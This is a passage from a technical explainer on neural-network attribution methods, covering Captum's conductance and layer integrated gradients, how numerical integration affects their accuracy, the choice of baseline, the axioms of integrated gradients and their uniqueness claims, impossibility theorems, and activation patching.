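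    torch.tensor([[1.0]]), baselines=0.0, n_steps=10,
    method="riemann_trapezoid", return_convergence_delta=True)
```

This network returns one number per example, so the call needs no target. The scores have the same shape as the layer's output, with one number for each hidden unit. A neuron method takes an extra argument, `neuron_selector`, and returns one number for each input feature.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out that the shared interface makes it easy to switch methods. Because the interface is the same, it is also easy to forget that the methods measure different things. Replacing `LayerConductance` with `InternalInfluence` gives an array of the same shape, but its values are sensitivities rather than shares of the output.

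### How hooks reach a hidden layer

PyTorch networks consist of modules, which each carry out one or more operations. A hook is a function that PyTorch runs whenever a particular module runs. A forward hook receives the module's output and can replace it, and a forward pre-hook does the same for the module's input. Hooks let a library read or replace a hidden layer's values without changing the model's code.

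Conductance uses the activations that real inputs produce, so its hook only records them. PyTorch's automatic differentiation then computes the gradients of the target with respect to the recorded activations.

Layer integrated gradients needs activations on a straight line, which the earlier layers may never produce, so its hook has to replace the layer's output as well as read it. Captum first runs the network on the input and on the baseline to get the activations $y$ and $y'$. It then runs the network on the original input again, with the hook replacing the layer's output with a point on the line between $y'$ and $y$. The gradient of the target with respect to that point goes into the integral. Ablation and activation patching also overwrite a layer's output, but they record the network's new output instead of a gradient.

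### LayerConductance step by step

`LayerConductance` uses the path form of conductance, which needs only the gradients at the layer and the movement of the activations. With `n_steps` set to $n$, Captum's source code from September 2025 does the following:

1. It chooses $n + 1$ values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, in increasing order.
2. It builds the inputs $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ and stacks them into one batch, a set of inputs that the network processes together.
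3. One forward pass records the layer's activations at every point, and one backward pass gives the gradients there.
4. It subtracts the activations at each point from those at the next, which leaves $n$ differences.
5. It multiplies each difference by the gradient at the start of that interval and adds up the products.

In symbols, the score of unit $j$ is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\big(y(\alpha_k)\big)\,\big[y_j(\alpha_{k+1}) - y_j(\alpha_k)\big].$$

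With two steps, the main example has points at $0$, $0.5$ and $1$. The first unit, $h_1$, moves by $0.5$ in each interval. Its gradient is $\alpha^2$, which is $0$ at the start of the first interval and $0.25$ at the start of the second, so its score is $0.125$. The second unit, $h_2$, moves by $0.25$ and then by $0.75$, with gradients $0$ and $0.5$, so its score is $0.375$. The exact scores are $1/3$ and $2/3$.

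We could also take each gradient at the end of its interval, which gives a right-hand Riemann sum. That rule overshoots by as much as Captum's falls short:

| Steps | Gradient taken at | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Sum minus true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | end of interval | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | start of interval (Captum) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | end of interval | 0.385 | 0.715 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
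| 10 | start of interval (Captum) | 0.285 | 0.615 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| exact | – | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 |

With $n$ equal steps, the total here is exactly $1 - 1/n$ using gradients from the start of each step and $1 + 1/n$ using gradients from the end. Over each step, the product $h_1 h_2$ changes by $h_2 \Delta h_1 + h_1 \Delta h_2 + \Delta h_1 \Delta h_2$. Start gradients omit the last term, and end gradients include it twice. The $\Delta h_1 \Delta h_2$ terms add up to $1/n$ over the whole path.

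Kokhlikyan and colleagues illustrate `LayerConductance` on a small network that predicts house prices. They plot the scores of the ten neurons in the last linear layer beside that layer's weights, and the two agree. When only a weighted sum follows a unit, the unit's conductance is its weight times the change in its activation. The weight is already part of the score, so the agreement confirms that the code runs as intended but isn't independent evidence that the scores find important units.

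### The convergence delta

The last column of the table is what Captum calls the convergence delta:

$$\delta = \sum_j \text{score}_j - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big).$$

Captum uses completeness to check the arithmetic. If the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`, it returns the convergence delta, which measures the departure from completeness, for each example. *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, Captum's PyPI page, recommends increasing `n_steps` from its default of 50 when the delta is large.

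The other setting that affects accuracy is `method`, which defaults to Gauss–Legendre integration. It chooses the points and their weights so that $n$ points integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2n - 1$ exactly. With $n = 2$, the points are $0.211$ and $0.789$, each with weight $1/2$. The average of $\alpha^2$ at those points is $(0.045 + 0.622)/2 = 0.333$, which matches the conductance of $h_1$. ReLU networks benefit less because their gradients have jumps, which no polynomial can match exactly.

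Integrated gradients in Captum uses both the points and the weights of the Gauss–Legendre rule, and layer integrated gradients runs the same code on the layer's activations. `LayerConductance` uses the points but ignores the weights. Its default is therefore a start-of-interval sum over unevenly spaced points, without the accuracy of Gauss–Legendre integration. The points never include $0$ or $1$, so the sum also leaves out a small piece of the path at each end. In the main example, 50 steps with the default give a total of about $0.974$, while 50 evenly spaced steps give $0.98$, which is slightly better.

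Choosing `riemann_right` doesn't produce the right-hand sum in the table either. In tdhook, a library with gradient helpers adapted from Captum, that rule places three points at $1/3$, $2/3$ and $1$. With these points, `LayerConductance` would still take each gradient at the start of its interval and would skip the first third of the path. The total for two steps would be $2/3$. For this class, `riemann_trapezoid` is the safer setting because its points are evenly spaced and include both ends.

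`NeuronConductance`, which breaks down one unit's conductance by input, does apply the weights in Captum's code. Two Gauss–Legendre points are enough for it to return exactly $1/3$ and $2/3$. However, it defaults to `riemann_trapezoid`, although its documentation lists `gausslegendre` as the default.

The example on Captum's PyPI page shows the effect of these differences. It uses a network with three inputs and three hidden units followed by ReLUs, and a baseline of zero. No hidden unit changes sign between the baseline and the input, so every gradient is constant after the starting point and the integral should be easy to approximate. Integrated gradients has a delta below $0.000001$ for both examples, while `LayerConductance` has deltas of $0.063$ and $0.108$, each 2% of the total.

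The 2% shortfall is exactly one step out of 50. At the baseline, every ReLU's input is $0$, where PyTorch sets the slope to $0$, so the first step, which starts there, contributes nothing. This explanation requires evenly spaced points, which are not the current default, so the printed numbers probably come from an older version. With the current default, the first point lies just above zero and the shortfall should be about 0.1%.

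The same page also gives two values for the conductance of one hidden unit on the second example. `LayerConductance` returns $-0.3488$, and the `NeuronConductance` scores add up to $-0.3453$. The exact value is $-0.356$. Captum's documentation says the two are always equal, but that holds only for the exact definitions, which Captum approximates.

These errors usually don't change which units rank highest. They matter more when someone compares small scores or interprets a difference of a few percent between two units.

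### What the delta cannot show

A small delta is good evidence that the integral has converged, but errors in individual scores can cancel. In the main example, averaging the start-of-interval and end-of-interval scores with a single step gives each unit $1/2$. The total is $1$, so the delta is $0$, but the correct conductances are $1/3$ and $2/3$. A better test is to double `n_steps` and check that each score stays the same.

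Users also can't tell from the delta whether the baseline was a good choice. The scores should add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ for any baseline, so the delta can be zero even for a poor one.

The delta can be large even when the integral is accurate. Consider $F(x) = x + x^2$, where the chosen layer computes only $x^2$ and a skip connection adds $x$. As $x$ goes from $0$ to $1$, the output rises by $2$, but the layer accounts for only $1$, so the delta is $-1$ however many steps we use. Transformers have a skip connection around every attention and MLP block, so a user who scores the output of one block should expect a large delta.

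While the hook overwrites the layer, the bypassing connection still carries its values for the actual input. The exact total of the layer integrated gradients scores is therefore the effect of an actual intervention, which replaces all the layer's activations with their baseline values and leaves everything else alone. The individual scores don't give the effect of doing this to each unit separately.

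The delta is not meaningful if the user sets `multiply_by_inputs=False`. Integrated gradients and several other classes offer this setting, which returns average gradients without multiplying them by the change from the baseline. In the earlier example with $y = -x$, layer integrated gradients gives $-1$ with the multiplication and $+1$ without it. The code still computes a delta in the second case, but it compares a slope with a change in output. `LayerConductance` has no such option because its definition includes the change in activations.

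### Memory and running time

Path methods make many copies of each input. With the default settings, `LayerConductance` turns eight images into $8 \times 51 = 408$ inputs and runs them all through the network at once. Setting `internal_batch_size` limits how many go through together, and the library adds up the results. This limit must be at least the number of examples for most methods, and at least twice that for `LayerConductance`, because each chunk needs two neighbouring points to form a difference.

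Splitting the batch shouldn't change the scores beyond rounding if the model is in evaluation mode. In training mode, a batch normalisation layer rescales each input using the others in its batch, so the interpolated copies would affect one another. Calling `model.eval()` first prevents this and turns off dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero.

The number of passes needed for a gradient score depends on the number of steps and examples, not on the number of units in the layer. Scoring 4,096 units for one image with conductance takes 51 forward and backward passes. Ablating the units one at a time takes 4,097 forward passes, including one for the original output. This saving is the main practical reason to use a gradient score instead of ablation, though the score may not predict what ablation would show.

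Kokhlikyan and colleagues published timings in 2020 for VGG19, an image classifier, on a single $224 \times 224$-pixel colour image. They used up to eight graphics processors (GPUs) with 16 GB of memory each, and 2,990 steps for integrated gradients.

| GPUs | Integrated gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6 s | 140.4 s |
| 4 | 26.4 s | 38.4 s |
| 8 | 15.1 s | 22.0 s |

These times are for scoring inputs, not hidden units, and are now mainly of historical interest. The 2,990 steps are about sixty times the default of 50, which would have taken about 0.7 seconds on one GPU at the same speed. Eight GPUs made ablation 6.4 times faster but integrated gradients only 2.8 times faster.

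### Settings that change the scores without an error

Most mistakes with an attribution library don't stop the program. They produce a plausible array of scores that answers a different question.

Captum uses a baseline of zero for every input if the user doesn't provide one. For images, this baseline is black only if black pixels have the value zero. Many image models first subtract the average colour of the training images, so their zero baseline is that average colour, a dull grey.

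Captum's code examples use a classifier that returns class probabilities, so anyone who copies them explains the probability rather than the score before the softmax. Suppose a layer's two units are the scores of two classes, and both rise from $0$ to $2$. If the target is the first class's score, layer integrated gradients gives the units $2$ and $0$. If the target is the first class's probability, which stays at $0.5$ throughout, it gives them $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. The second unit now appears to matter because increasing it lowers the first class's probability.

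The option `attribute_to_layer_input` sets whether the scores are for a layer's input or its output. In the demonstration network on PyPI, the first linear layer takes in three numbers and puts out three, so both results have the same shape, and you can't tell from the arrays alone which side was scored. For the first example, the exact conductances are about $-0.59$, $-1.55$ and $-1.01$ for the input, and $0$, $0$ and $-3.15$ for the output.

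**Token indices.** A language model receives text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by its index in the vocabulary. The average of two indices is the index of some third, unrelated token, so interpolating between them is meaningless. Methods that interpolate inputs normally stop with an error when given indices, and Captum's *FAQ* has an entry on such errors. But if the model's code converts its inputs to whole numbers, `LayerConductance` can run anyway, along a path of unrelated tokens.

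The usual solution is to interpolate the tokens' embeddings instead, which `LayerIntegratedGradients` does when the user selects the embedding layer. Its default baseline is still token index zero. In GPT-2's vocabulary that is the exclamation mark, so the default compares the text with a row of exclamation marks. BERT's index zero is the padding token, which is a more reasonable baseline.

**Activation functions under DeepLIFT.** DeepLIFT replaces the ordinary gradient of every nonlinear operation with a multiplier. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* explains that software most commonly keeps a dictionary of the operations to replace. An operation missing from the dictionary keeps its ordinary gradient. Captum long relied on module hooks to make the replacement, but a function call such as `torch.relu(x)` has no module to hook. In the saturation example,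 a missed operation would give the hidden unit a score of $0$ instead of $1$. The program would still run, but the convergence delta would be $-1$, so requesting the delta can reveal the error.

By June 2026, Captum's source code had rules for many such function calls, including ReLU, the exponential and the sigmoid. It also had a rule for multiplying two changing quantities, which the published version of DeepLIFT lacks. In the main example, this rule gives each unit a score of $1/2$, as layer integrated gradients does.

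The new rules make some scores depend on how the function is coded. For activations $3$ and $2$ with zero baselines, the rule for `torch.minimum` gives each unit a score of $1$. If the code instead computes the minimum as $y_1 - \max(y_1 - y_2, 0)$ with a ReLU, the Rescale rule gives scores of $0$ and $2$, as in the previous section.

Calling the same ReLU module more than once causes a related problem, because each call has its own input and output but the hook stores them in the same place. Using a separate module for each call avoids this. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* reports that Captum has, since version 0.6.0, raised an error for reused modules in LRP, another method that replaces gradients with its own rules.

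Most of Captum's neuron methods accept a range of neurons as well as a single one. When given a range, Captum scores the inputs for the sum of those neurons' activations, not for each neuron separately. If an input raises one neuron's activation by $1$ and lowers another's by $1$, it gets a score of zero.

### Current releases and language models

As of July 2026, the latest version of Captum on PyPI was 0.9.0, which requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later. The piwheels page *captum* lists its release date as April 17, 2026. The previous version, 0.8.0, came out in March 2025 and was the last to support Captum Insights, an interactive tool for viewing attributions.

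Captum added dedicated support for language models in version 0.7.0, in December 2023. The user writes a text template with gaps, along with the words that fill them and a replacement for each. In an example from the release notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the original sentence describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the replacements describe Sarah, a doctor in Seattle. Captum scores how much each detail affects the model's response about the person's interests. Such replacements are a more natural comparison than a row of zeros, but the scores still depend on which ones the user picks.

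Version 0.8.0 extended the gradient-based part to gradient times activation and to GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over random baselines. It also let the methods that alter the prompt reuse earlier computations through the model's cache. Captum's *API Reference* lists two main classes, `LLMAttribution` and `LLMGradientAttribution`, which both score parts of the prompt, not hidden units. The gradient-based class uses layer methods, but it applies them at the embedding layer, where each position corresponds to one token. To score neurons inside a language model, a user has to call a class such as `LayerConductance` directly and handle token indices and connections that bypass the layer.

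### Other libraries

Inseq specialises in models that generate text and scores the earlier tokens for each token the model produces. Its gradient attribution module imports eight classes from Captum, including `IntegratedGradients`, `DeepLift` and `LayerIntegratedGradients`, but not `LayerConductance`. Because the two libraries share much of the code for these methods, agreement between their results is weak evidence that either is right.

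Interpreto, released in 2025, works with Hugging Face text models for both classification and generation. It combines text attribution with concept-based explanations, which look for meaningful patterns across many hidden activations. Captum's layer methods score individual neurons or filters, whereas Interpreto's concept methods first search for a better unit to explain.

TransformerLens and nnsight give access to the model's internals and leave most of the scoring to the user. TransformerLens loads many open language models into a common design with named hook points, so the same analysis code works on all of them. Its standard loading function also rewrites some weights by default. This keeps the predicted probabilities the same but changes some hidden activations, so scores for those activations may not match those from the original model. nnsight instead wraps the original PyTorch model.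 The user can read or replace the input or output of any module in ordinary Python code, and can run that code on large models hosted elsewhere.

TransformerLens and nnsight can each compute gradient times activation in a few lines of code, or replace the same activation and measure the new output in a few more. Captum can also replace activations through `LayerFeatureAblation`, which sets units to a baseline value one at a time or in groups. But activation patching, which takes the replacement value from another prompt, is easier in the other two libraries. Captum is more convenient for computing an established score on an arbitrary PyTorch network, while TransformerLens and nnsight are more convenient for checking that score against an intervention.

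## Baselines, paths and what completeness guarantees

Even exact scores depend on two choices, the baseline and the path from it to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to settle the choice of path with axioms, properties that any good attribution method should have. They argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies all of them, but their proof had a gap. Later work closed the gap for input scores, though the repaired argument does not cover conductance. The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use.

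### Six axioms and a claim of uniqueness

The axioms are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature's score is not zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for $aF_1 + bF_2$ are $a$ times the scores for $F_1$ plus $b$ times the scores for $F_2$.
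- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Completeness: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Plain gradients violate sensitivity when the network saturates, and DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and completeness together, and that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

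Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged one exception, which is to average the scores from several paths. The Shapley value does this by switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in output, and averaging over every possible order. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole output of $1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each input $1/2$, because the output rises only at the second switch, and each input is switched second in one of the two orders. They called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

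*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows geometrically how the path divides the output between the inputs. For the product $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, the path crosses a unit square with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis. The score of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The diagonal gives $1/2$ to each. The curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ gives $1/3$ and $2/3$, the conductances in the main example above. A path along the bottom edge and then up the right side gives $0$ and $1$. Completeness holds for all three paths because the two areas always add up to the area of the square, which is $1$.

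### The borrowed theorem

The claim about path methods rested on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on dividing a project's cost among its participants. In that setting, the cost is a smooth function of the participants' demands, a larger demand never lowers it, and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that neural networks meet none of these conditions. A network's output has corners, so it is not smooth everywhere, and it can fall when an input rises, so some scores have to be negative.

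Allowing negative scores also allows paths that double back. Lundstrom and colleagues again use the product $x_1 x_2$, now with input $(1, 0)$ and a path that goes up to $(0, 1)$, across to $(1, 1)$ and down to $(1, 0)$. The first input's score rises by $1$ on the way across, and the second's falls by $1$ on the way down. This method satisfies all four axioms in the claim. But Friedman's theorem allows only averages of monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction, and those cannot give a negative score here.

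An example in the same paper shows how little completeness guarantees by itself. With input $(1, 1)$, a path can circle the square clockwise any number of times before following the diagonal. Three circuits give scores of $3.5$ and $-2.5$, which still add up to $1$.

To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom that they call non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, then no score may be negative. With this axiom, linearity, dummy and completeness do single out the averages of monotone path methods. The proof turns a network into a cost function:

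1. Take a smooth network $F$ and add a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls on the way from the baseline to the input.
2. By the new axiom, the scores for the sum are not negative, so Friedman's theorem applies and they are an average over monotone paths.
3. The linear function's scores are known, and linearity allows us to subtract them, which leaves the scores for $F$.

The result extends to networks with ReLUs if the paths don't run along the corners, where the gradient is undefined. This condition matters for completeness too. Lerma and Lucas note that $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient anywhere on the line $x_1 = x_2$, so integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ is undefined. Software still returns scores. If the code computes the maximum as $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + x_2$, PyTorch takes the ReLU's slope at zero to be $0$, so $x_1$ scores $0$ and $x_2$ scores $1$. Swapping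 $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the code swaps the scores. The scores add up to the correct total both times, but symmetry and implementation invariance fail.

The repaired theorem still allows many methods, including the Shapley value. Adding symmetry doesn't single out the straight-line path, because symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input. Lerma and Lucas construct paths that are straight in those cases and curved in others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) rules out such paths by requiring that the scores stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every input and baseline. Integrated gradients is the only method with a single monotone path that satisfies both this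 requirement and symmetry.

Excluding averages of paths requires a stronger axiom, such as proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the baseline is zero, this axiom requires each score to be proportional to its input. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 2)$, integrated gradients gives proportional scores of $9$ and $18$, while the Shapley value gives $10$ and $17$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for investors sharing a return than for features of a network, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best. Integrated gradients is therefore unique only if you already want the properties that distinguish it, and none of those properties concerns what happens when someone changes a unit.

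### What a baseline means at a hidden layer

A baseline of zeros, such as a black image, seldom produces zero activations deeper in the network, because most layers add a constant, called a bias, to each unit. Suppose a unit computes $y = \max(2x + 3, 0)$ and the output is $4y$. As $x$ goes from $0$ to $1$, the activation goes from $3$ to $5$ and the output from $12$ to $20$. Layer integrated gradients compares the unit's activation with its value on the baseline input and gives the unit a score of $8$, while gradient times activation implicitly compares it with zero and gives $20$.

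Both numbers are correct. The score of $8$ is how much this unit contributes to the change from the baseline input, and $20$ is how much it contributes compared with being off. Two methods may disagree about a unit in a network with biases only because they use different baselines.

Shrikumar and colleagues used the activations on the baseline input when they tested scores for hidden units in 2018. Lundstrom and colleagues instead set units to zero in their tests, reasoning that a ReLU unit at zero indicates its feature is absent. That reasoning is plausible for one unit at a time, but a whole layer of zeros may be impossible. If a layer consists of $\max(x + 1, 0)$ and $\max(1 - x, 0)$, no input makes both units zero. A comparison with zero then depends on how the later layers respond to a state that no input produces.

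Taking a layer's baseline activations from a baseline input avoids endpoints that no input could produce. But any unit with the same activation for the baseline and the actual input gets a layer integrated gradients score of zero, just as black pixels do with a black baseline. Suppose the output is $y_1 y_2$, a bias holds $y_1$ at $3$ for every input, and $y_2$ goes from $0$ to $1$. Then $y_1$ scores $0$ and $y_2$ scores $3$. Setting $y_1$ to $0$ would make the output $0$, so a low score is not evidence that a unit can be removed without affecting the output.

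### Paths that double back

The path that conductance follows need not be monotone, as the earlier example of a unit that rises and falls back showed. A scaled-up version of that example has

$$h_1 = 4x(1 - x), \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad G = h_1 h_2,$$

with $x$ moving from $0$ to $1$. The output is $0$ at both ends, and the conductances are

$$\mathrm{Cond}^1 = \int_0^1 x\,(4 - 8x)\,dx = -\frac23, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}^2 = \int_0^1 4x(1 - x)\,dx = \frac23.$$

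The first unit's attribution increases by $1/6$ as its activation rises and decreases by $5/6$ as its activation falls, because the same change in activation affects the output more when $h_2$ is larger. Layer integrated gradients gives both units $0$.

These conductances break non-decreasing positivity. Since $h_1$ starts and ends at $0$, a monotone path between the two sets of activations can't change it, so $G$ stays at $0$ along every such path. Neither $G$ nor $-G$ ever decreases, so the axiom rules out negative scores for both. By linearity, the scores for $-G$ are the negatives of the scores for $G$, so both units must get zero. Layer integrated gradients gives them zero, but conductance doesn't. The repaired theorem therefore doesn't cover conductance as a method for scoring hidden units, even though it covers the integrated gradients that conductance divides up.

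Dhamdhere and colleagues offer no uniqueness result for conductance and defend it as the natural way to split integrated gradients with the chain rule. The score of $-2/3$ accurately describes what happened while the input moved. But at the actual input, where $h_2 = 1$, raising $h_1$ would raise the output, so it would be wrong to conclude from the negative score that the unit suppresses the output there.

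### Averaging over baselines

If no single baseline is right, one can average over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which draws baselines from the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right].$$

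Each sample uses one random training example $x'$ and one random point $\alpha$ on the line from it to the input. The scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues show that linearity, dummy and implementation invariance still hold unchanged, and that completeness, sensitivity and symmetry hold after some rewording. The same average works at a hidden layer if each training example's activations there are used as a baseline.

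Averaging scores over several baselines combines the results of different comparisons. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, weighting the baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ equally gives scores of $1/4$ for $x_1$ and $3/4$ for $x_2$, which match neither baseline's own scores.

Averaging over baselines also doesn't fully remove the blind spot. When a unit affects the output only through a weight $w$, its averaged score is $w$ times the difference between its activation and its mean baseline activation, so a unit at that mean still gets a score of zero. In nonlinear networks, positive and negative scores from different baselines usually don't cancel exactly, and the mean activation is at least a more typical value than the one a black image produces.

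In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients before its scores satisfy completeness. They also compared blurred images, random noise and the most distant possible image as baselines. A blurred image still represents missing information, but it favours fine detail because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. The most distant image avoids the blind spot for pixels that match the baseline, but it contains a lot of information about the original. They reached no conclusion about which baseline is best, so the user still has to decide what to compare the unit's activation with.

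### Complete scores and local questions

People often use attribution scores to answer questions about small changes, such as whether the output would rise if a feature rose a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that complete and linear methods can be no better than guessing at answering such questions.

They treat the problem as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the scores at an input $x$ and has to choose between two hypotheses about what the output does when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ and the others stay fixed. One hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the other that it falls. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good it is:

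- Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, for the model on which the test does worst.
- Sensitivity, which here has nothing to do with the axiom, is the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true, again for the worst model.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets $1/2$ for each. Under two assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based on complete and linear scores can do better than

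$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

One assumption is that some of the baseline lies outside the range of small changes, as a black image does for most pixels. The other is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include, for each of the two behaviours, every continuous function that follows that behaviour near $x$ and continues outside in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can satisfy this. A "linear" attribution method here meets a weaker condition than the axiom above. If the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's own function.

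The proof needs only models that depend on a single feature. Completeness then fixes the score as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, whatever path the method uses. Consider a layer with one unit and

$$G(h) = h(1 - h),$$

and let $h$ go from $0$ to $1$. The output is $0$ at both ends, so the score is $0$, but the slope at $h = 1$ is $-1$. The function $-G$ also gets a score of $0$, and its slope at $h = 1$ is $+1$. A constant function gets $0$ as well, with slope $0$. The same score is compatible with an output that falls, rises or stays put when the unit rises.

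In the same way, we can extend any two behaviours near $x$ to functions that get the same score. If the test rejects the first hypothesis with probability $p$ given that score, its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity is at most $p$, so the two sum to at most $1$.

The gradient is not complete, but it gives the right answer for small enough changes. In the example it is $-1$, the correct slope. It fails for larger changes, and for those Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly at many nearby points. They estimate that, for a model whose output changes no faster than its input, it takes about 20,000 evaluations to find out whether a 5% change to ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%.

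#### Average cases and experiments

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider random models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at $x = 1$ the score and the slope have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time if the average of $x^n$ over the baselines is between $1/2$ and $1$. This condition isn't sufficient as printed, but the result holds if the baselines also average zero. For example, with $n = 2$ and baselines of $0.866$ and $-0.866$, the signs differ for 31% of models. With $0.866$ as the only baseline, they differ for about 1%, because a baseline close to the input makes the score resemble the slope.

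Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, chose 20 test examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested how well attribution scores could predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

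The tabular results are more informative than the image results, because the image tests changed single pixels and users reading a map of scores usually care about whole regions. None of the experiments scored hidden units.

### Does the theorem apply to hidden units?

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for a model's input features. Applying it to hidden units is an inference that treats the later layers $G$ as the model and the activations as its features. Whether the inference holds depends on the method, the baseline and $G$.

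The theorem applies only to methods that are complete and linear with respect to $G$. Layer integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does conductance once we fix the input and the earlier layers. Gradient times activation and internal influence are excluded because they aren't complete. The unit's baseline activation must also lie outside the range of changes in question, which excludes units that have barely moved from their baseline.

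The theorem applies only if the layers after the unit are flexible enough to produce the functions in its proof. In many classifiers, each class score is just a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so a unit's attribution score divided by its change in activation is exactly its slope, which predicts the effect of a change of any size. The theorem doesn't apply at that layer. It matters more for early and middle layers, which are followed by several nonlinear operations.

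The theorem covers every model in a rich class, but a user has one trained network, and training may favour functions for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't exclude this. Their experiments are evidence against it for inputs, but the question remains open for hidden units until someone compares the scores with actual changes.

A better reply is that these scores were not designed to measure what the theorem is about. For $h(1 - h)$, a score of $0$ is correct because moving the unit from $0$ to $1$ does not change the output, and the slope at $1$ is a separate fact. This defends the score but not the usual way of reading it. People routinely take a positive score to mean that increasing the unit would increase the output, but a complete score supports that reading only if the later layers are close to linear between the baseline and the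 actual activation.

Two later papers misdescribe the theorem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents it as the unsurprising result that linear models cannot capture highly nonlinear ones, but $h(1 - h)$ is simple, and the proof needs only functions with a few linear pieces. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients satisfies both.

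### Rankings when features are correlated

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result, about retraining a model. If two features are strongly correlated, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio, a model can predict equally well by relying on either. Income may therefore get the higher score after one training run and the ratio after the next.

They show that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

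- It is faithful, meaning that it puts the feature with the higher score first.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every trained model.
- It is complete, which here means that it decides every pair and has nothing to do with sums of scores.

If two models score a pair of features in opposite orders, any single ranking that puts one feature above the other must contradict one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked this short proof in the proof assistant Lean. How much the result matters depends on how often such pairs of models arise, and they report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For neural networks, their argument applies only if training makes one feature in each correlated group dominate. Their remedy is to average the scores over many trained models, which leaves the correlated features tied.

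The result matters when generalising from one network to others trained on the same data. Comparing hidden units across networks first requires a way to match them, because unit 12 in one network need not correspond to unit 12 in another. The result does not prevent ranking the units of one fixed network, since differences in scores between two networks may reflect real differences in how they compute their outputs.

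## Changing a unit and measuring the effect

Testing whether a score equals the effect of changing a unit requires changing the unit and running the rest of the network again, because axioms and baselines can't show this. Researchers have done this for several of the scores above, and the agreement ranges from almost none to nearly perfect. But these experiments can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, and later layers sometimes compensate for a missing unit, which makes it look less important than it was.

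### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or the unit's average over many inputs, and measures how the output changes. Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a contrasting input instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how to look for the parts of a language model that recall where the Colosseum is:

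1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" move.
4. Repeat for every component.

The contrasting prompt determines which components the experiment can find. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark but not the language, so it reveals components that deal with landmarks. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would reveal components that deal with language. Setting a component to zero removes both kinds of information, so a drop in the output is harder to interpret.

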